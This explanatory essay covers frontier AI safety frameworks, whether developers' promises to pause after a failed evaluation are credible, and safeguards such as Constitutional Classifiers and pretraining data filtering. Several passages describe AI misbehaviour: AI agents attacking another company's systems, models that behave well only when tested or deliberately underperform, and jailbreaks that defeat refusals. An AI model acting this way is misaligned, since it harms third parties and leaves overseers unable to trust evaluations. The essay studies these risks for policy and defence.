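# Credibility of consequences after an AI system fails a safety evaluation

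## What is supposed to happen when a model fails a safety evaluation

AI developers test new models for danger before releasing them, and the largest developers have published rules for what they will do when a result is bad. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the highest level of cyberattack capability in its rules. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that by 18 August it had stopped some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It did this partly because of what it had determined about Astra and partly because its AI agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July.

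A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will respond to the results of safety evaluations. Once a model reaches a stated level of capability or risk, called a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, delay or stop. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes much the same process, in which developers set thresholds beforehand, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are missing. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had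 counted twelve published frameworks.

### When a model counts as failing

A model fails an evaluation when its result calls for a consequence under rules stated beforehand. This use of "fail" is slightly odd, and what counts as failing depends on the test.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, and a model fails it by doing well. For example, OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* that a model meets its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, largely on its own. OpenAI placed Astra at that level on 1 September, the first of its models to reach it. Such a result does not mean that the product is defective. The skill that triggers the rule may also be one that customers want,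 since companies that defend networks would pay for much the same ability.

Thresholds worded like this one are hard to convert into a test score. Most capability tests are easier than the real task, so a low score is decent evidence that the model is far from the threshold, but a high score doesn't settle whether the model has reached it. Anthropic adapted to this in October 2024 when, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. Under such a rule, a model fails when the developer can no longer make that case, which is weaker than showing that the model is dangerous.

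Other evaluations test whether the safeguards around a model hold. A red team, whose job is to break the safeguards, tries to get forbidden help from the model or to gain access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the team succeeds, the safeguards have failed. Safeguards that pass can still fail later because attackers keep adapting. For this reason, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard against chemical and biological misuse but does not guarantee it.

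Developers also test the model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives people, cheats on its tasks or enters systems without permission. What counts as failing these tests is much less clear. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), one way for a model at the lowest misalignment threshold to count as acceptable is for the company to assess it as "very unlikely" to have the propensities that significant harm would require. This is a judgment about something like character, and it has no obvious pass mark. A model that can tell it is being tested might also behave well only during the test, or deliberately score low on a capability test, so bad conduct can make the evidence from other tests unreliable too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological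 risk.

In most frameworks, a high capability score triggers the rule, and whether the developer may continue then depends on the safeguards. A model can fail a capability evaluation and still be released on schedule. A dangerous capability should force a delay when the safeguards are not ready.

### From threat to consequence

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop these ideas in 2023, set out their common structure in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He calls it an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons.

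Few people have the expertise to produce such a weapon, but an AI model might one day give would-be attackers the expert advice that most of them lack. Karnofsky thought that the best models of 2024 probably could not do this. If a later model could, the danger would be hard to contain, because users can often talk a model out of its refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. Anyone who obtains the weights can also remove the refusals altogether, so a model that behaves well with ordinary customers could still be dangerous if stolen.

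The threshold for that threat, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire," is a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

Researchers cannot directly test whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. The ideal experiment would give determined people with no relevant training basic equipment and the model, then compare their success at making a weapon with that of a control group without the model. Researchers can approximate this with equally hard laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, but such studies are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert act as a future model, advising participants over a chat channel, and then turn the transcripts into automated questions. The cheapest method, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask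 the model chemistry and biology questions. If it does worse than a person working without an advanced model, it is unlikely to give much useful advice.

Somebody then has to decide what the result means. A model may look harmless because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or dangerous because it memorised similar questions during training. To address part of this problem, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with the developer acting when tests suggest that the model is getting close to the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

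In his example, the consequence is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting weapons advice from it, and may keep the weights only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Since nobody can un-train a model, this probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

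Much of the scheme's appeal is that people who disagree about AI can both accept it. Someone who expects dangerous models soon gets safeguards soon, and someone who expects them in decades, or never, agrees to little more than some testing. Karnofsky also hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safeguards. This depends on developers being unable to deploy without them. A developer that expects to deploy anyway has much less reason to invest in safeguards early, and an if-then commitment does not by itself give anyone the job of enforcing it. Karnofsky acknowledges this, describing commitments that companies adopt voluntarily and that regulators could potentially enforce, and assuming for the sake of the example that the benefits exceed the costs.

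### What the consequence can be

The mildest outcome is more safeguards. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving protections against chemical and biological misuse that include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), continual red-teaming and security controls on the weights. Even this outcome can increase the computing power a company needs. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system it described in August 2026 uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

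A developer can also restrict the model, or its most dangerous functions, to vetted users. It then loses some customers but still has a product to offer. If it delays the release instead, no customers get the model until it ships, and rivals may catch up in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

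Halting training is harsher still, because it also delays whatever the developer would have built on the finished model. OpenAI's two-week pause in August applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and to the latest models intended for deployment. The company wrote that meeting its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Only Karnofsky's ban on storing the model is harsher than such a halt.

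METR's comparison gives a rough idea of how many developers have put each of these in writing. All twelve frameworks provide for safeguards on deployment, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. One of those eight was a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Magic and NVIDIA have conditions for halting development but not deployment, while Naver, Amazon and xAI have conditions for halting deployment but not development. Fewer frameworks include the consequences that are more disruptive to the developer, though the differences are small, and METR recorded only whether a condition exists, not how firmly it binds.

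### The rules now in force

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at "Critical" capability also needs them during development. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

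Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets "alert thresholds" below the capability levels it considers critical. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. It may release the model once it judges the remaining risk acceptable. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company terms, states that an internal governance body must approve a safety case before a broad release. A safety case is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable.

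Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but withdrew that unconditional commitment in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It also promises regular Risk Reports on its own models, which must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

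In the latest versions published by autumn 2026, the three sets of rules compare as follows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; revision announced August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| What must follow a crossed threshold | Planned safeguards for that threshold and a published risk analysis; delay only under conditions tied to rivals | High: sufficient safeguards before deployment. Critical: also during development | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external release |
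| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | An internal governance body |
| Who can change the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Trust | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |

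Anthropic requires extra approvals when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. In those cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on Anthropic's board, must agree. Anthropic also provides for external reviewers, who may publish their criticisms of certain Risk Reports but have no veto.

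The last row of the table matters more than it may seem, because the companies often use that power. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind is on its fourth version since May 2024. OpenAI has changed its policy less often, and most of the text dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the company announced a rewrite in the same month it first thought a model might have reached the Critical level.

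A revision can tighten the rules as well as loosen them. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, which would be stricter than requiring a check before release. In an older and smaller case, Anthropic loosened a rule. Its review of its first year under its policy (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. The company argued that the old interval led to rushed and worse testing, which may well be right, but it was extending a deadline that it had itself missed.

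Laws have begun to attach duties to these documents, which OpenAI addresses in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under the frameworks, the people who decide whether a threshold calls for a delay work for, or sit on the board of, the company that the delay would hurt. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that a further pause, in September 2026, put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has called for common standards so that careful developers do not fall behind. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to stop alone, arguing that if one developer pauses and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Both companies accept that a consequence can be right in principle and still put a single developer at a greater disadvantage than it is willing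 to accept.

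## When a promise to stop is believable

A developer that promises to delay a model if it fails a test decides whether to keep that promise later, when the model is finished, the test has been failed and a rival's plans have to be considered. Economists and game theorists have studied promises like this since the 1950s, mostly in the context of wages, wars and inflation. They found that whether a promise is sincere when made has very little effect on whether it is kept.

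*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could promise not to overrun its adversaries after winning a decisive lead in AI. It defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe. But people can believe a promise by mistake. Game theorists are stricter and call a promise credible only if whoever made it will still prefer to keep it when the time comes.

### Where the idea comes from

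The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows its value to him and has no reason to believe that he would walk away at $17,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying. A seller who knows about the bet has to believe that he would walk away at that price, so the buyer gains by making it worse for himself to pay more.

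Schelling applied the same reasoning to threats. Sometimes a person threatens only what he would do anyway, such as cutting prices if a competitor does. Other threats would hurt the person who carries them out, and these fail unless he can "rearrange or display his own incentives" so that he would have a reason to follow through. Schelling also noticed that once such a threat has failed to deter, both sides would like to undo it. An AI developer's announced consequence is an extreme case, because the developer both makes the threat and is its target.

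Reinhard Selten turned this into a formal test, which he named "subgame perfect" in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. In an ordinary equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own plan. A subgame-perfect equilibrium has to meet that condition from every decision point onwards, including points that the players never expect to reach. This rules out plans that rest on empty threats. In the *Award ceremony speech* for Selten's Nobel prize, Mäler explained that threats and promises are often empty because carrying them out would not be in the player's interest.

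Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same problem in government policy. Suppose it is best for nobody to build houses on a certain flood plain, but best to protect any houses that are built there with dams and levees. A government can announce that it will not protect them. People who understand its situation will build anyway, because they know the government will change its mind once the houses exist, and it then builds the dams and levees.

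This is time inconsistency, where the best plan today includes a later step that will no longer look best when the time comes to take it. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period example, the policymaker choosing in the second period treats people's earlier decisions as fixed, although those decisions depended on what people expected the policy to be. Each choice is the best available at the time, but the result is worse than a rule would have produced.

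### A small game, solved from the end

Suppose a developer announces that it will delay any model that fails a certain safety evaluation until the safeguards are ready, and then one of its models fails. The developer can keep its promise and take a loss D, or break it by releasing on schedule and take a loss R. D consists of lost revenue, lost ground to rivals and the work on safeguards. R consists of the damage to its reputation, the staff who leave, the legal penalties it expects and its own share of the expected harm.

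Solving such a game starts with the last decision, in which the developer complies if R is at least D and reneges otherwise. Outsiders who can estimate R and D can work this out on the day of the announcement, so when R is below D they should expect a release whatever the developer has said.

An announcement alone is weak evidence that a developer would carry out the consequence it promised. If p is the chance that the model fails, a developer that makes the promise expects to lose p × D or p × R, whichever is smaller. When R is near zero, that loss is almost nothing, so the developer will promise in return for even a little goodwill.

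Suppose the delay would last three months, the new model would earn $100 million a month, and the safeguards would cost $100 million. If the developer breaks its promise, it expects to lose $300 million from staff departures and lost trust. It also estimates a 20% chance of a $500 million fine and a 1% chance that the release leads to an accident costing the company $20 billion.

| $ million | Rival six months behind | Rival three weeks behind |
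|---|---|---|
| Delayed revenue | 300 | 300 |
| Work on safeguards | 100 | 100 |
| Customers lost to the rival | 0 | 900 |
| **D, cost of complying** | **400** | **1,300** |
| Staff and trust | 300 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 100 | 100 |
| Own share of expected harm | 200 | 200 |
| **R, cost of reneging** | **600** | **600** |
| Developer's choice | Comply | Renege |

If the rival is six months behind, the developer can finish the safeguards and still release first, but if the rival is only three weeks behind, it has the market to itself for about ten weeks, and keeping the promise costs the developer $700 million more than breaking it. The company, its values and the wording of its promise are the same in both columns. The developer would have kept its promise only if doing so lost it no more than $200 million in customers. Industry leaders seem to see their own position similarly. Axios'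 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among them that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

R may also fall as the rival gets closer to releasing an equally dangerous model, because the developer can tell itself that some of the harm would happen anyway and attribute less of it to its own release.

The developer has to make its promise before it knows which column it will be in. An outsider who thinks the two columns are equally likely should give the promise even odds of being kept. A promise made when a company has a long lead can also stop being credible later, even if its wording stays the same.

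### Raising R and lowering D

One way to make the promise credible is to penalize breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers can pledge to act safely. The pledge takes effect only if all parties agree. If one of them acts unsafely, either the developer that kept its word or an outside institution punishes it. Developers that refused to pledge are not punished. A developer that punishes another also slows itself down, so there is reason to expect less punishment between companies when the race is close.

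In the close-race example, an outside penalty would have to be at least $700 million to change the decision. If the developer thought it had only a 50% chance of having to pay, the penalty would have to be $1.4 billion. It must also be hard to persuade the enforcer to waive the penalty. Schelling pointed out that the seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet.

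The other way is to make keeping the promise cheaper. *Coordinated Pausing* examines how developers could all pause when one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. If the rival in the example paused too, the developer would not lose the $900 million of customers, and D would fall back to $400 million, below R. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) instead models firms that agree in advance to share part of the profits from winning the race. Winning is then worth less, so a firm has less to lose by delaying. In that model, firms do not want to back out of an early pledge after learning more about the competition, and they have the most reason to join when the race is most dangerous.

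A developer can also lower D on its own by building the safeguards before the test. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, uses nuisance lawsuits to illustrate how paying costs early can make a threat credible, since money already spent is no longer a reason to back down. If the developer in the example had nearly finished its safeguards, a failed test might delay the release by two weeks and cost about $50 million in revenue. The rival would still be a week away. This is probably the most practical option for a single company, though the company has to pay for safeguards on every model, including those that would have passed.

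Schelling's advice on threats suggests dividing the consequence as well. A donor's threat to end all foreign aid is hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt both sides so much. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse of funds is believable, and the first few cuts make later ones more believable. Short pauses at early warning signs would work the same way, whereas a single rule that halts everything at the final threshold puts the whole of D into one decision.

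*Demonstrating Restraint* also discusses foreclosure, which means making the unwanted action difficult or impossible. A developer could hand the release decision to somebody else. The comparison of R with D would then matter less than the incentives of whoever makes the decision and whether the developer can take back control of it.

### Whether reputation is enough

Developers test and release models repeatedly, and if a company breaks its word once, people may not believe it next time. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because future dealings are worth more than the gain from cheating now. The table included lost trust as a single sum of $300 million. Treating the situation as a repeated game gives a better idea of how large that sum could be.

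Suppose the developer faces this choice once a year, and that being trusted is worth v to it each year, after subtracting what it will cost to keep later promises. If outsiders catch it reneging, they never trust it again. Let δ be the developer's patience, meaning the value today of a dollar next year. The lost trust is then worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv / (1 − δ). If R₀ stands for all the other costs of reneging, honouring the promise pays when

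R₀ + δv / (1 − δ) ≥ D,

which, when D is larger than R₀, is the same as

δ ≥ (D − R₀) / (D − R₀ + v).

In the example, R₀ is $300 million, the expected fine plus the developer's share of the harm. Let v be $250 million a year. With the rival three weeks behind, D − R₀ is $1 billion, so δ has to be at least 0.8. A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents has a δ of 0.9. It would lose $2.25 billion in future trust by reneging, which is more than the $1 billion, so it complies even in the close race.

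Voluntary promises are more credible here than in the one-off game, but this depends on generous assumptions, including that outsiders never forgive the developer. If they forgive it after two years, the loss falls from $2.25 billion to about $430 million and the developer breaks its promise.

The promise is also believable only if trust will still be valuable later. If one release could decide the race, δ has to be multiplied by the chance that the competition is still open a year later. With δ at 0.9, the product drops below the required 0.8 once each release has more than a one-in-nine chance of deciding the race. If that chance is one in two, the lost trust is worth only about $205 million. The prize for winning would also make D larger, so a decisive release weakens the promise in two ways. AI company leaders who believe that one model might decide the race have the least reason to protect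 their reputations when that model is up for release.

In theory, credibility suffers even more when everyone knows which round is the last. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain store that faces a potential competitor in each of a series of towns and wants to deter them with price wars. In the last town it has no later competitor to deter, so it gives in. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the second-last town would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten did not expect well-informed people to behave this way, and nobody knows which AI release would be the last one that matters. The paradox is more useful as a warning about how much of a reputation's value depends on later rounds than as a prediction.

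Outsiders must also be able to see the breach. If they notice it with probability m, the expected loss of trust is m times as large as it would be if detection were certain. In the example, the developer complies only if it believes the chance of detection is at least 44%. *Conditional Recall* (2025) makes the general point that reputation depends on accurate monitoring as well as patient players, and credits it to the economists Kreps and Wilson.

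Schelling thought that staking one's reputation on a promise requires both the original promise and the final outcome to be public. His example was the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not fixed what each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had done so, and this made the announcement implausible. A developer that publishes its promise but not its test results has a similar problem.

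Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that share the risk of a disaster and can each choose to slow down. Slowing down is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

### Does a careful developer need to bind itself?

A developer that cares about safety might say that it will stop when stopping is right, and that only a careless company needs binding constraints. This is partly true, because caring about other people raises R. If the developer in the example counted $500 billion of harm to everybody instead of $20 billion to itself, the expected loss from a 1% chance of an accident would be $5 billion, and it would comply in either column. Fudenberg and Koh also note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account.

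Outsiders cannot observe how much a company cares about safety, and a company that cares very little can describe itself in the same words as one that cares a lot. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even companies that want to put safety first cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement, because shareholders may press them to cut corners.

*Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains that until 1977, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a policymaker free to choose could always do what a good rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott answered that a rule also changes what other people do before the policymaker acts. In their example, a government with the right goals still ends up paying for levees. They argued that policymakers should not have discretion, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules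 vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising this result was, since the problem appears even in a society of identical households.

Something similar could easily happen inside an AI company if product teams put off building safeguards because they expect a safety-minded leadership to make an exception for a finished model. When the model fails its evaluation, adding the safeguards means a long delay, with customers waiting and a less careful rival close behind. The leadership may then sincerely decide that releasing the model is the lesser evil. If the teams had known there would be no exception, they would have built the safeguards sooner, and the leadership might never have faced the choice. So even a careful developer can gain from binding itself, especially if its leaders expect that reasonable arguments for an exception would sway them under pressure.

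### When binding does harm

The opposite objection is that nobody can write good rules for a technology that changes this fast. A test may turn out to measure the wrong thing, or a threshold may require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. Schelling himself noted that giving up flexibility is wasted unless the other side can see and understand it, and that a negotiator who commits too firmly can get stuck in a position that makes agreement impossible. Anthropic gave similar reasons for withdrawing its unconditional promise.

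The objection is right about rules that fix every detail years ahead. It is weaker as a case for leaving the decision open, because discretion helps only if the developer would respond differently to real and false alarms. Suppose that half of all failed tests in the close-race example are false alarms with no risk of an accident, and the other half carry a 2% risk. R is then $400 million for a false alarm and $800 million for a real one. D is $1.3 billion in both cases, so the developer releases the model even if it knows the alarm is real. Discretion would help only if D were between the two values of R.

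Schelling also argued that a threat should leave as little room for judgment as possible, because if its limits are unclear, both the side making it and the side facing it will look for a way out when the time comes. AI developers have mostly left plenty of room for judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them on whether they would halt development if safeguards fell short. The best four scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less. One of the top four, xAI, had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

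Kydland and Prescott suggested a compromise that suits AI fairly well, with rules simple enough for everyone to notice a deviation and a slow process for changing them except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that Congress legislate economic rules that would take effect only after two years. Two years is far too long for AI, but the delay only has to outlast the decision that creates the temptation to weaken the rule. If a weaker rule could not apply to any model that the developer had already begun to test, the developer could still correct a bad rule for its next model, but could not use the correction to release the one that had just failed. The emergency exception is the hard part, because a company that has to wait will see a rival three weeks behind as an emergency.

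## What developers train when they expect to be tested

A developer usually knows about a safety evaluation long before it has a model to test. It can use the time to build safeguards or keep dangerous material out of the training data. It can also look for ways to get a good result without making the model much safer. Announcing a consequence for failure can therefore do some good before the test, even if the developer would probably not follow through. The benefit depends on how much the developer expects to lose if the model fails.

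### What a failure costs

The economics of deterrence largely goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which treats offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits. According to the summary on FindLaw, a legal reference site, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is positive. If the gain is g, the penalty is f and the chance of getting caught is p, a risk-neutral person offends when g is greater than p × f, so doubling the penalty deters them as much as doubling the chance of getting caught.

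A developer acting alone can more or less choose the smaller penalty, whereas a court does not let a convicted thief swap the fine for something cheaper. The penalty in Becker's rule is therefore the smaller of D, the developer's loss from complying, and R, its loss from reneging.

A developer planning a model may have a fair idea of D, since it announced the consequence itself. R is harder to predict because it depends on how closely the public, the staff and the courts will be watching if the model fails. Suppose the developer thinks R is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, in hundreds of millions of dollars. If D is 5, there is a 50% chance that R is higher, in which case the developer complies and loses 5. Otherwise it reneges and loses R, which averages 2.5 in those cases. The expected cost of failing is therefore 3.75. For any D up to 10, the expected cost is D − D²/20.

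The test also has to catch unsafe models. Suppose it catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Making a model safe then lowers the developer's chance of failing by only 50 percentage points, because a safe model can still be flagged.

| | D = 2 | D = 5 | D = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the developer complies after a failure | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Expected cost of failing | 1.8 | 3.75 | 4.8 |
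| Expected penalty for an unsafe model (× 0.6) | 1.08 | 2.25 | 2.88 |
| Expected penalty for a safe model (× 0.1) | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Saving from making the model safe | 0.9 | 1.88 | 2.4 |

Raising D from 2 to 5 adds 1.95 to the expected cost of failing, but raising it from 5 to 8 adds only 1.05. A harsher announcement increases this cost only in cases where the developer would comply, and those cases become rarer as D rises. Once D reaches 10, the developer never complies, and the expected cost of failing stays at 5 for any higher D.

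A harsher announced consequence can deter more developers and still leave slightly more unsafe models on the market, because developers carry it out less often. Suppose the cost of making a model safe is spread evenly between 0 and 5 across models, and developers pay it whenever it is below the value in the last row of the table. With D at 2, they make 18% of models safe. The test catches 60% of the rest and developers hold back 80% of those, which leaves about 43% of all models unsafe and on the market. With D at 8, they make 48% of models safe but hold back only 12% of the rest, which leaves about 46%. This suggests that harshness is a weak way to keep unsafe models off the market, but it assumes that the mild consequence protects the public just as well once a developer carries it out, and a different spread of costs could reverse the result.

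If the test caught 90% of unsafe models with the same rate of false alarms, making its model safe would reduce the expected loss of a developer facing a D of 5 by 3. With the original test, no announcement could make that reduction larger than 2.5. Raising R would also help. If R ranged from 5 to 15, a developer facing a D of 8 would comply 70% of the time, and its expected loss from failing would rise from 4.8 to 7.55.

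Juries at London's Old Bailey convicted more often when punishments became milder, according to *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018). The paper covers trials from 1772 to 1871, a period in which Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another and the American Revolution temporarily stopped Britain from transporting convicts. Hjalmarsson told the American Economic Association that a harsh law may fail to deter if the people who apply it find it disproportionate. The effect is probably stronger when an AI developer judges its own model, because the developer, unlike those jurors, has something to lose by finding a failure, though the Old Bailey trials can't show how much stronger.

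### Building safeguards before they are due

The best evidence that an expected test can change what a developer builds comes from Anthropic. Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025 and later led the rewriting of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says such policies were meant as "forcing functions". A company that has publicly said training a certain kind of model is unsafe without certain protections will try hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something very much like the policy.

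Much of that resistance comes from Constitutional Classifiers. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritised them largely because of the policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The developer writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate a large set of examples. The developer then trains two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off midway.

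Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every forbidden question in a field. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had gotten answers to all ten test questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model. That version also refused too many harmless requests. An improved version blocked over 95% of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

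Anthropic published this in January 2025 and in May activated the protections that its policy required, so it had a working version of the main safeguard about four months before the consequence took effect. Complying would have been much harder if the company had started in May. It has since become easier still. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens all traffic with a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and needs very little computation, then sends only the suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding one. This cut computation more than 40-fold compared with having a large classifier read everything, and the system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

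Karnofsky's claim is about what Anthropic would otherwise have done, and he is not a neutral witness. But Sharma and colleagues also state, in a footnote to their paper published a year before his essay, that they did the work under the company's policy commitments. It was also work that a company might easily neglect. Several departments had to run the classifiers in their own systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and get partners that sell access to the models to follow the same rules. Karnofsky thinks that without the commitments, only some people would have made this a priority, and protection would have been weak. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

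It is more doubtful that the protection would stop a serious attacker. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay estimated that anyone can jailbreak any current model with about ten hours of work, but said they had thought about it for only perhaps five hours. Cunningham and colleagues report that the universal jailbreaks people found against the 2025 design took an average of 27 hours, and the only one they found against a stronger design took 100. Experts working outside the bounty programme also broke a later version, with considerable effort and automated tools. Even 100 hours is not much for a group prepared to spend months making a weapon. The policy probably led Anthropic to build a safeguard it would otherwise have built later or less well, but that does not show that the policy prevented an attack.

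The same policy was much less effective for the next thresholds, which would have required Anthropic to protect its weights against state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models severely enough to have a similar effect. The earlier urgency disappeared, and staff could either try long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

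We would expect roughly this when D is very large. It also shows that a developer needs something it can realistically build. If making a model safe costs more than any saving in the table, the developer won't do it, and announcing a harsher consequence won't change that. Karnofsky concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

Karnofsky also thinks that most of the pressure came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that the goal was public and had the leadership's support. Missing it would mean embarrassment, annoyed managers and worse performance reviews. These penalties are small, but the company is likely to impose them. He therefore argues that the policy can keep much of its force without a promise to pause. A sceptic could reply that the leadership cared so much about the goal because missing it might have stopped a launch. Karnofsky accepts that this is an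 open question, and Anthropic's record under the new policy should help answer it.

### Taking the hazard out of the training data

A developer can also try to build a model that never learns the dangerous material. If this works, the model legitimately passes the capability test and no consequence is due. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on all the data, and the others on versions without documents related to biological weapons.

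A program first searched each document for terms on a long list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The strictest filter removed the rest. A milder one used a small language model to read those documents and put back the harmless ones during the last part of training. Running the small model took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

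O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Choosing the longest answer was correct 46% of the time, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

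Next they trained the filtered models on the missing material, as someone with access to the weights might. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Training on unrelated text, which quickly undid one of the best alternative defences, restored none of the dangerous knowledge.

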